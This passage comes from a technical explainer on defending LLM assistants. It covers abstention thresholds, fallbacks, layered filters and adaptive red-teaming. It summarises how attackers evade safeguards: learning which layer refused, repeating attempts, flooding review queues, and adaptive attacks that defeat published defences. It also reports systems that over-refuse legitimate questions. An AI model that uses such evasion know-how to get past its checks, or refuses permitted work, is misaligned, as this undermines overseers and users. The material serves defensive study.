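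The 5% limit is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. At a threshold of 0.78, an answer that a visitor receives has a 7.3% chance of being wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) cites another method, COIN, that limits the error rate among delivered answers. COIN's guarantee also holds with high probability for the developer's particular calibration set, whereas conformal risk control guarantees the 5% limit only on average over all the sets the developer might have collected.

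Both guarantees depend on future questions resembling the calibration questions. The tourist office's questions may change in summer, when more foreign visitors arrive, or after the town opens a new bridge. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which also tunes its thresholds on a separate set of questions, claims no such guarantee because the questions may change. The developer can reduce this risk by collecting recent questions and setting the threshold again after every change to the model.

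An adversary deliberately breaks the condition that the questions be a fair sample of what visitors ask. Suppose someone discovers that the assistant always says, with 95% confidence, that the bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. That person can ask the same question 1,000 times and get 1,000 wrong answers from a system with a 5% error limit. The mathematics is still correct, but the limit applies only when the condition holds.

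A system can instead adjust its threshold as it learns which answers were wrong. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies this approach when an adversary controls the feedback. It is generally impossible to control the error rate strictly in that setting, so the method aims to shrink the average excess over the limit as the number of questions grows. This helps in the long run, but it doesn't protect visitors who ask questions while the system is still adjusting.

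### Whether models abstain when they should

Developers would have less need for thresholds and fallbacks if models reliably admitted what they couldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise, lacked a necessary detail or asked about events after the model's training. Some were mathematics problems with everything but the final question removed. The datasets also included answerable questions, to catch models that abstained too often.

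Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A second model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on about 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the reasoning models often invented one and solved the resulting problem. Their reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering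 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognised that a problem was unsolvable but didn't abstain.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results suggest that abstention depends more on what training rewards than on whether the model reasons. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and o4-mini only 2.6%, although both are reasoning models. AbstentionBench also found, in one series of models released after each stage of training, that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct results. The four larger models in the Nature article, all from 2025, did abstain more when the stated threshold rose, but not enough.

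A system prompt that describes when to abstain is a partial remedy. In AbstentionBench, it increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but the tourist office could add one in an afternoon.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Saying "I don't know" is only one possible fallback, and often not the best.

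| Fallback | When it helps | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" | Nothing better is available | The user gets no answer | It withholds many right answers |
| Ask for clarification | The question is ambiguous or lacks a detail | One more message | The model lacks the fact, so the reply doesn't help |
| Offer several answers | A few answers are plausible and the user can check them | The user has to choose | The right answer isn't among them |
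| Retrieve sources | A document probably has the answer | A search and more text to process | The source is missing, false or only loosely relevant |
| Use a stronger model | The question is difficult but not obscure | A slower, more expensive call | Both models make the same mistake |
| Pass to a person | Errors are serious and the person can check | Staff time and delay | The person is overloaded or approves too readily |

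The value of the fallback also changes the threshold. If it is worth v points on average, after subtracting its cost, the system should answer only when q − (1 − q)L is greater than v, which means:

q > (L + v) / (1 + L)

A good fallback lets the system be more cautious because it raises the threshold. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75 if the fallback is worth nothing. If a member of staff can usually find the date, v might be 0.6, and the threshold rises to 0.9. If visitors find "I don't know" so annoying that it is worth −0.2, the threshold falls to 0.7.

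Clarification works when the user has the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. No search or stronger model can answer that without the dog's weight, but the owner can supply it in one message. A visitor can just as easily say which bridge they mean. If the visitor has already named the footbridge, another question only delays the assistant in saying that it has no date.

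A short list of answers is a compromise between one answer and none. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) trains a policy that chooses between a single answer, a set of plausible answers and abstention. A set such as "1931 or 1932" might satisfy a curious visitor, but someone engraving a plaque needs a single year.

Retrieval is the obvious fallback for the footbridge question, because the town archive may well have the opening date. But Kalai and colleagues note that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing convincing. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of models that assess liver injury from drugs, warns that a response can cite genuine records while overstating what they show. For example, a newspaper report of a ceremony on the footbridge in 1931 doesn't prove that it opened that year. The system should check the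 new answer against the retrieved source and abstain if the source doesn't support it.

A stronger model helps most with questions that need careful reasoning. It is less useful for obscure facts, on which even the large models in the Nature article were overconfident.

People can add knowledge that no model has. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which pharmacists working with a language model were 1.5 times as good at detecting serious harm as pharmacists working alone. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends sending every medication alert to a clinician and never letting the model change a prescription. But a clinician who sees only the alerts won't catch interactions that the model misses, and the paper mentions that GPT-4 missed several important ones in simulated cases.

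At a threshold of 0.78, the tourist office's system would withhold 329 of 999 answers, and a person reviewing them at three minutes each would need more than 16 hours. A hurried reviewer who sees mostly correct drafts may start approving them without checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The office can measure this by mixing in drafts with known errors. If the reviewer approves 30 of 100 such drafts, human review stops only 70% of the errors that reach it. Asking the reviewer to look up the date before seeing the model's answer should help, though it takes longer.

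### When attackers trigger the fallback

A fallback that takes extra time or money gives attackers a new target. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safety filter flag harmless requests, so that the system refuses legitimate users. The attacker doesn't need to extract harmful content. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies attacks that make a reasoning guardrail reason at great length before giving a verdict, which slows the system and raises its costs.

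Uncertainty-based fallbacks could have the same weakness. An attacker could send the tourist office hundreds of confusing questions and fill the staff's queue, so that a visitor with an urgent question waits for hours. If every doubtful question triggers ten samples and a call to a large model, the attacker can also increase the office's costs. Limits on requests per user, the length of each check and total spending would contain the damage, but an attacker with many accounts can get around the per-user limit.

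The developer also has to decide what the system does when a fallback is unavailable. If it releases the original answer whenever the human review queue is full, an attacker can bypass review by filling the queue. If it withholds the answer, the attacker can deny service to everyone. Withholding is safer for bus times and medical advice. For the age of a footbridge, the office might show the answer with a warning, although some users will ignore the warning.

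A fallback that searches the web also exposes the assistant to prompt injection. Attackers could make the assistant uncertain to trigger a search, so retrieved pages need the same checks as any other input.

### A trial in drug-safety reporting

Drug companies must process large numbers of reports about possible side effects, and a mistake in one could hide a danger or create a false alarm. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial system that turns Japanese reports into English summaries and sends doubtful ones to people. The researchers trained a language model on reports from the drug company GSK, then added three checks.

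The first check converts each incoming document into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the nearest reports in the training data. A document that is too far away, such as an encyclopedia article sent by mistake, is passed to a person or discarded. In a small test with 25 unrelated documents, the check distinguished them from genuine reports fairly well but not perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.80.

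The second check uses the company's drug dictionary to look for drug names in the Japanese report and the English summary. If a name appears in only one of them, such as a painkiller that the summary adds, the system takes the report out of normal processing for correction by software or a person. This rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented, but it could miss misspelled names. A similar check on side effects often failed to find matches even in human translations, so it would have sent many sound reports for review.

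The last check highlights the words with the highest token entropy to show reviewers where to look. In the trial, summaries that experts judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, so a rule that sent high-entropy summaries to reviewers would have tended to select the accurate ones. The developers suggest that the model may have been most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. Plotting an error-coverage curve would have revealed the problem before anyone set a threshold.

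Experts judged only 73 of 210 summaries (35%) clinically accurate. With the other 65% inaccurate, even a perfect detector would have to withhold at least 63% of all summaries to keep the error rate among the rest below 5%. The fallback would then handle most summaries, and a better model would save more staff time than a better threshold.

Hakim and colleagues also give a reason to block some errors before a person sees them. A reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember the name as real. The drug-name check should therefore run before review, and the reviewer should see a warning with the mismatch marked instead of an unmarked summary that contains the error.

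The system was a proof of concept, and *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the field, found that much of the research is still at that stage. In *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration consider routine tasks such as finding duplicate reports increasingly suitable for automation. They would leave the final decision on whether a drug caused a side effect to experts, because nobody has yet described that judgement in steps that a computer can follow and a person can check.

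## Combining the layers

Adversarial training, filters, source checks and uncertainty estimates each miss some failures. How much a combination helps depends on how often its layers fail on the same inputs, which can't be determined from their separate miss rates.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both:

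P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ = 0.3, the share is 1% + 0.3 × 9% = 3.7%. If ρ = 1, the share is 10%, so the second layer adds nothing.

In the middle case, the second layer catches 90% of all attacks but only 63% of those that got past the first. That is still a large improvement, so correlated layers can be worth having. But a layer can be completely redundant even when the correlation is moderate. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 2%, all of which the weaker layer also misses, the weaker layer adds no protection. The correlation is still only 0.43, because it can't reach 1 when the miss rates differ. Developers should count the attacks that get past both layers as well as calculating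 the correlation.

### How false refusals add up

If any layer can refuse a request, adding layers reduces misses but increases false refusals. Three layers that each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests together refuse 1% if they all refuse the same requests and 3% if they each refuse different ones. The developer can reduce false refusals by refusing only requests that several layers flag. The table shows the results for three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests.

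| The system refuses if | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer objects | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two layers object | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three layers object | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Refusing a prompt only when two layers flag it, instead of one, cuts false refusals by a factor of 100 but lets through 28 times as many attacks. That might be acceptable when the risk is a rude poem about the mayor, but not when it is help with weapons.

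When layers make the same errors, more attacks get past all of them, but fewer harmless requests are refused overall. A new layer that works very differently from the others may catch attacks they miss, but it may also refuse harmless requests they would have allowed.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A layer that cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% reduces this to 9.5%. Limiting the attacker to 10 attempts has almost the same effect, at 9.6%.

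Real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured success rates for prompt injection with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for the first two models come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests may differ, so the table does not rank the models.

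| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |

One likely reason for the gap is that some harmful requests succeed much more often than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each request its own chance of success. Suppose half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request succeed only 43% of the time, because half the time that request never works. If the attacker chooses a new request at random for each attempt, the figure returns to 63%. A system that resists long attacks on one request may therefore be more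 vulnerable to an attacker who will accept success on any request.

Extra safeguards also help less over many attempts than a single test might suggest. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

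### Why layers miss the same cases

Engineers learned long before language models that systems developed separately can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem. The paper also cites a test of programs written by 12 AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent.

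Safeguards can share weaknesses. A guard model built from the same base model as the assistant may fail on the same disguised requests. Two filters trained on the same published jailbreaks may both miss a new one. Filters from different developers may still rely on the same signal, such as the wording of the request, and so miss harmful requests that sound innocent.

Anthropic's tests suggest that combining classifiers that use different signals helps even when their training data are similar. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe and two text classifiers on the same kind of data. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's lowered the attack success rate substantially, while averaging the two text classifiers' scores brought only a modest gain.

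The researchers compared the pairs at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, so the better pair's advantage didn't come from refusing more of them. They chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every pair look slightly better than it would on new attacks. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain their advantage.

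Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a larger difference between types of safeguard. The study tested five checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, about what independent errors would produce.

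Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10%, and together miss 3.7%, have n = ln 0.037 / ln 0.1 = 1.43. By the stricter of Yang's two measures, which doesn't count sending an action to a person as stopping it, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and all four only 1.65. The rules and a single judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, while the rules with any one judge missed between 7 and 14. Using a judge from another company made little difference.

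But an independent layer can still be weak. On a set of actions involving cloud services, which the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53%. Adding rules for cloud services lowered that miss rate but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the rules can word an action to avoid them.

Some overlap arises because cases that are hard to judge are hard for most checks, however those checks work. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap to difficulty, depending on how it is measured. In a different system, Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between most pairs of layers, but two runs of the same attack on the undefended model also correlated at 0.62. Much of the apparent shared weakness in the layers came from some harmful requests being easier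 to get through than others.

### Layers that interfere with one another

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven layers together on Vicuna-7B, which is easy to jailbreak. Six of the layers were a guard model, two probes, two filters for unusual text and a system prompt reminding the model to refuse. The seventh made several slightly altered copies of each request, compared the model's answers to them and returned one from the majority.

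The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Alone, it let through 3% of attacks, while all seven layers together let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the other six layers raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 26% to 83%. A second type of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, so there was a good reason to want another layer, but the other six weren't very good.

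Testing layers separately is not enough to measure how well they work together. Without the guard model, the researchers attacked each of the six remaining layers alone and counted the requests that got past every one, which predicted an attack success rate of 47%. When they attacked the six layers together, the success rate was 57%.

Testing the layers separately also underestimated refusals, predicting that the full seven-layer system would refuse 60% of harmless prompts when it actually refused 83%. Of the 100 harmless prompts, the system refused 23 that no layer had refused alone, probably because some layers changed what the model and later layers received. For example, a model may treat a request with a few altered letters as suspicious only if it has just been told to be careful. Developers should therefore set thresholds with all the layers running.

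### Learning which defence to use

A system can learn which defence to trust for each input, instead of letting every layer refuse. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3 8B, combining three defences to reduce both hallucination and vulnerability to attack.

The simplest is based on the uncertainty filter that Yao and colleagues proposed alongside their work on hallucinations as adversarial examples. It calculates the entropy of the model's first output token and rejects the question if the entropy is above a threshold. Yao and colleagues used a single threshold, while Abouzaid and colleagues set a separate one for each dataset.

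The more effective attack was harder for the filter to detect. Spelling changes raised entropy by only 0.12 on average, but made the undefended model fail on 88% of questions in one dataset. Synonym changes from a tool called TextFooler raised entropy by 0.55 but caused failures only 65% of the time.

The next defence uses R-Tuning, which trains the model to say whether it is sure. After the model answers, the system asks if it is sure and calculates:

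c = p(sure) / ( p(sure) + p(unsure) )

If "sure" has a probability of 0.6 and "unsure" 0.2, c is 0.75.

The last defence changes the model's internal representation of the text. The representation is a matrix X with one row of numbers per token. The method finds the direction v₁ that accounts for most of the variation in X and removes it:

X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

If v₁ points along the first of two axes, removing this direction moves a token from (3, 1) to (0, 1). The rationale is that attacks often exploit this dominant direction, so removing it should make them less effective. Unlike the other two defences, this geometric method never makes the model refuse to answer.

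A small neural network then combines the three. Its 31 inputs include the entropy, the model's certainty, the size of the geometric change, the number of words and the dataset that the question came from. In the version called ML routing, the network picks one defence and uses its answer. In LWV fusion, it gives each defence a weight and averages their probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose three defences estimate the probability that a claim is true as 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Fusion takes the weighted average, 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.70, while routing picks one defence, which might be the geometric method with its estimate of 0.8. Fusion is less sensitive to one bad choice, but it also dilutes the estimate of a defence that is clearly right. Routing did better in most of the tests.

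One of the 31 inputs measures how much a question's meaning has changed from the original. A researcher who altered the question can calculate this, but a deployed system doesn't have the original. It also wouldn't normally have information about which dataset a user's question resembles, so the network's test results may be better than a real system could achieve.

### FreeLB as a comparison

The researchers compared their system with the undefended model, each defence alone and FreeLB, an older form of adversarial training. This method, introduced in *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), shifts embeddings within a fixed limit, much as continuous adversarial training does. It takes several small steps in the direction that increases the model's loss:

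δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ )

Here δₜ is the change so far, gₜ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, α is the step size, and Π brings the result back within the limit. The method averages the model's weight updates over all the steps and applies the average once. Computing these updates takes little extra work, because the calculation that finds gₜ already does most of it.

Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and explicitly set security aside. It raised the average score of BERT, an early language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on a standard set of language tasks. FreeLB is a reasonable baseline for defences against small text changes, but beating it doesn't show that a system is better than adversarial training designed for current attacks.

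### Counting the questions the system refused

Abouzaid and colleagues tested the system on FEVER (checking facts), HotpotQA (combining several facts), CSQA (common sense) and SIQA (social situations). They then attacked the questions with misspellings, lookalike characters and synonyms. They report accuracy only for questions the system answered, so comparing it with a defence that never refuses requires multiplying this accuracy by the share of questions answered. On clean FEVER questions, the system with routing refused 14.1% and answered 95.1% of the rest correctly, which is 81.7% of all questions (0.951 × 0.859).

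The table uses the same calculation for every dataset. The last column and the columns for the other methods show the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Questions | Undefended | FreeLB | Geometric method | Routing: accuracy when answering | Routing: refused | Routing: correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, clean | 51.8% | 76.3% | 81.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 81.7% |
| HotpotQA, clean | 44.0% | 46.8% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 22.2% | 68.5% |
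| CSQA, clean | 68.1% | 74.1% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 0.1% | 89.3% |
| SIQA, clean | 52.6% | 82.1% | 80.0% | 91.6% | 0.3% | 91.3% |
| FEVER, attacked | 24.5% | 67.3% | 76.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 16.9% |
| HotpotQA, attacked | 51.0% | 43.8% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| CSQA, attacked | 48.0% | 22.1% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| SIQA, attacked | 40.6% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 3.0% |

On clean questions, routing is clearly better than the geometric method for CSQA and SIQA, level for FEVER and worse for HotpotQA. This comparison understates routing's value if wrong answers are harmful. On FEVER, routing answered 4.2% of all questions wrongly, compared with 18.4% for the geometric method, and got the same number right. On HotpotQA, its share of right answers was 10.7 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers was 11.4 points lower. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong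 answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. Testing the geometric method with a simple confidence threshold would have been useful, because it might have achieved some of the same benefit without a router.

The results are much less encouraging on attacked questions, which are still legitimate. A visitor in a hurry might well ask when the "footbrigde" opened. Routing refused 81% of the attacked FEVER questions and answered only about 17% correctly, whereas the geometric method alone answered 76% correctly.

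The reported attack success rates hide this problem because many of them equal 100% minus the refusal rate. For LWV fusion on FEVER, for example, the refusal rate of 70.09% and the attack success rate of 29.91% add up to 100%. By that measure, every question the system answers counts as a successful attack, even if the answer is right, and a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The paper defines attack success as the share of attacked inputs that lead to wrong answers. Under that definition, the rate for routing on FEVER would be about 2% instead of the reported 13.2%.

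These tables have other oddities, so small differences in them are weak evidence. The undefended model did better on attacked HotpotQA questions than on clean ones. For LWV fusion on clean CSQA and SIQA questions, accuracy and refusals add up to exactly 100%, so the refusal column may contain the error rate.

The same system refused 97.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 85.7% of a collection of real jailbreaks. NeMoGuard, a specialised jailbreak detector, refused 96.4% of those jailbreaks, but it had been trained on prompts from that collection. These figures are hard to interpret without a matching set of harmless requests, because a system that refuses most questions with typing errors may be refusing anything unfamiliar. On attacked questions about climate science, a subject absent from its training, routing answered about 18% correctly, compared with 27% for the undefended model.

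Abouzaid and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, and they note that an attacker might exploit both the individual defences and the network that chooses between them. An attacker who could steer every question to the weakest defence would only have to beat that one. The CSQA and SIQA results are good evidence that a router can improve ordinary answers, but they don't show that it improves security.

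### What a refusal reveals

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked a pipeline of filters and a model one layer at a time. They succeeded on 71% of a set of dangerous requests, while standard attacks had a success rate of 0%. The attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. Their summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), recommends hiding this information by giving all refusals the same format and response time.

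A cascade makes this harder, because an early check can refuse almost immediately while a later one has to wait for the answer. Running every check each time would remove this difference in timing but also much of the cascade's saving. The developer could instead hold back refusals for a fixed time, which takes little computation but makes some legitimate users wait longer to find out that they need to rephrase.

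Uniform refusals don't solve the whole problem, because an attack developed on a different pipeline and transferred to the target still succeeded 33% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping the models used as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, since attackers can practise on a public model as much as they like. A developer who builds on an open model can at least fine-tune it on private data and add a check that works differently, such as a probe or a set of rules.

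The test system was smaller than commercial ones, so the exact rates may not apply to them. It was also allowed to flag 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products.

### An order for the checks

For the tourist office, a sensible order would be:

1. Limit what the assistant can do, for example by not letting it change bookings.
2. Check the request, and any web page or document the assistant reads, for attacks, using a cascade to save money.
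3. Let the model draft an answer. Adversarial training has its effect here.
4. Check the request and draft together for harmful content.
5. Compare the draft's claims with the leaflet and other trusted sources.
6. Estimate uncertainty for claims that no source covers, and use a fallback if confidence is below the threshold.
7. Send any new answer from the fallback through steps 4 to 6 again. Text that it retrieves also has to go through step 2. After one or two rounds, abstain.

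The harm checks come before the uncertainty estimate partly to avoid paying for ten sampled answers that the system won't show. This order is also safer, because if the model is unsure how to answer a harmful request, a fallback that searches the web or calls a stronger model could give the attacker a better answer than the original one.

The developer should test the layers together in this order and repeat the test after changing any part. Even a change meant to make the model more truthful can weaken its refusals, so the harm filters may have more to catch.

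### When the checks disagree

The checks test for different things, so apparent conflicts between them are often easy to resolve. If an answer is true but harmful, for example, its accuracy is no reason to show it. The table gives rules for the most common cases.

| Situation | What the system does | Reason it records |
|---|---|---|
| The harm check clearly objects, whatever the other checks find | Refuses | Won't answer |
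| The harm check is unsure | Uses a better check or asks a person | Under review |
| A trusted source contradicts the draft | Corrects the draft | Corrected |
| A trusted source supports the draft, but repeated answers vary | Answers from the source | Answered |
| No source covers the claim, and confidence is high enough | Answers | Answered |
| No source covers the claim, and confidence is too low | Uses a fallback | Doesn't know |
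| A check fails or gives no usable result | Tries again, then withholds the answer if an error could be serious | No result |

The case is harder when the model refuses but the filters find nothing wrong. The model may have misunderstood a harmless question, such as where to shoot the footbridge at sunset. But if the filters could overrule the model, an attacker who fooled them would also bypass the model's refusals. It is safer to invite the visitor to rephrase, or to pass the question to staff.

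Refusals should be recorded separately from cases where the assistant doesn't know the answer, because the two problems need different fixes. If the assistant refuses too many harmless questions, the developer should adjust the filters or the training. If it often lacks an answer, the office should add documents. A single refusal rate, like the one Abouzaid and colleagues report, can't show which problem a system has.

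Cases sent to a person for review should also be counted separately. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when these referrals counted as catches, but 9.8% when they didn't. Changing how they were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The lower figure is right only if someone reviews the cases in time.

Missing results are just as easy to misread. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the model that graded answers for harm declined to grade 240 of them. Another model judged 167 of these to be successful attacks, so treating ungraded answers as safe would have hidden many of the worst failures.

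The visitor doesn't need to see all these categories. Someone who asks for a rude verse about the mayor should get the same polite refusal whichever layer blocked the request. Someone who asks about the footbridge should learn that the office has no reliable date and that the town archive may have one. On dangerous subjects, however, an attacker can infer even from "I don't know" that the request got past the filters. For those subjects, the assistant can give its standard refusal whether a filter blocked the request or the model was too uncertain to answer, and the system can log the real reason.

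## Testing the whole system against attackers who adapt

Once the layers work together, the developer has to test them against people who study the system and change their approach after each refusal. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. Such attacks have broken most of the published defences that looked nearly perfect against fixed lists of prompts. They also make it much harder to interpret a test in which no attack succeeds.

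### Setting up the test

The developer should decide which failures count before anyone attacks the system. For the tourist office's assistant, the list might include mocking a real person, obeying an instruction hidden in a web page, revealing where the mayor walks on Sundays, and giving a date that no source supports. Without such a list, the testers may disagree about whether a mildly rude limerick counts as a failure.

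The developer also has to decide what the attacker knows and can access. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know its exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments cover only unaware attackers, and it claims no robustness against those who know the rule. Most attackers would see only the assistant's answers, but if the office uses an open model, they can practise on a copy. The developer also has to limit the attacker's attempts, hours or money.

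The test then has three stages:

1. Attack each layer alone, to find out what it can catch.
2. Remove one layer at a time from the full system and attack what remains.
3. Attack the complete system, including its tools and fallbacks.

Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time against the complete system, 5% without the request filter and 22% without the exchange classifier. The request filter then adds little protection, although it may still save money by blocking some requests early. The testers should also measure false refusals at each step.

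Each version of the system needs a new attack search with the same budget. Attacks that got past every layer will mostly still work after the developer removes a layer, so replaying them doesn't show what else an attacker could do without that layer.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Fixed lists of attacks take little effort to run and make results easy to compare, but they go out of date. Companies patch widely shared jailbreaks and use them to train filters, so a system can block every prompt on a list and still fail on a new variation.

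In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen image-classifier defences published at leading conferences, even though their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They tested twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated prompts, scored the results and used the best prompts to generate new ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences.

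| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: extra instructions or markers around the text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training: further training against attacks | Circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering: a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
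| Secret checks: a hidden test for injected instructions | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences for injection and 2% against MetaSecAlign. PIGuard, the most resistant filter here, had missed few injections in the *BELLS-O* comparison.

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on weak or prepared attacks doesn't generalise, and that developers need to search for strong new attacks during training. SecPO does this, and its better results fit their argument, although its own developers ran those tests.

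On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. A developer should therefore hire some human testers and tell them how the defence works.

These rates don't predict how often ordinary attackers succeed. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and their attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a service can hide. They also tested the defences mostly one at a time, so the rates in the table don't apply to a complete layered system. They report, however, that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks either.

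### When the attacker can react

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the ICML machine-learning conference, measures how much an attacker gains from seeing the system's replies. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model tries to manipulate another. In one, the defending model evaluates a research paper, and the attacker can slip forged review scores into the author's reply. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees the result of each, while the defender starts afresh every time.

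| Defending model | Success on the first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the test ended. (Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their conference abstract.)

More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so the researchers measured the effect of learning separately. They gave all attackers 15 attempts per trial on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36.

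The researchers then replayed successful attacks. These worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model but only 11.8% of the time on the other two, so attacks collected from one model are of little use for testing another. Because about a third of replays failed even on the same model, a developer should replay a saved attack several times before concluding that a fix works.

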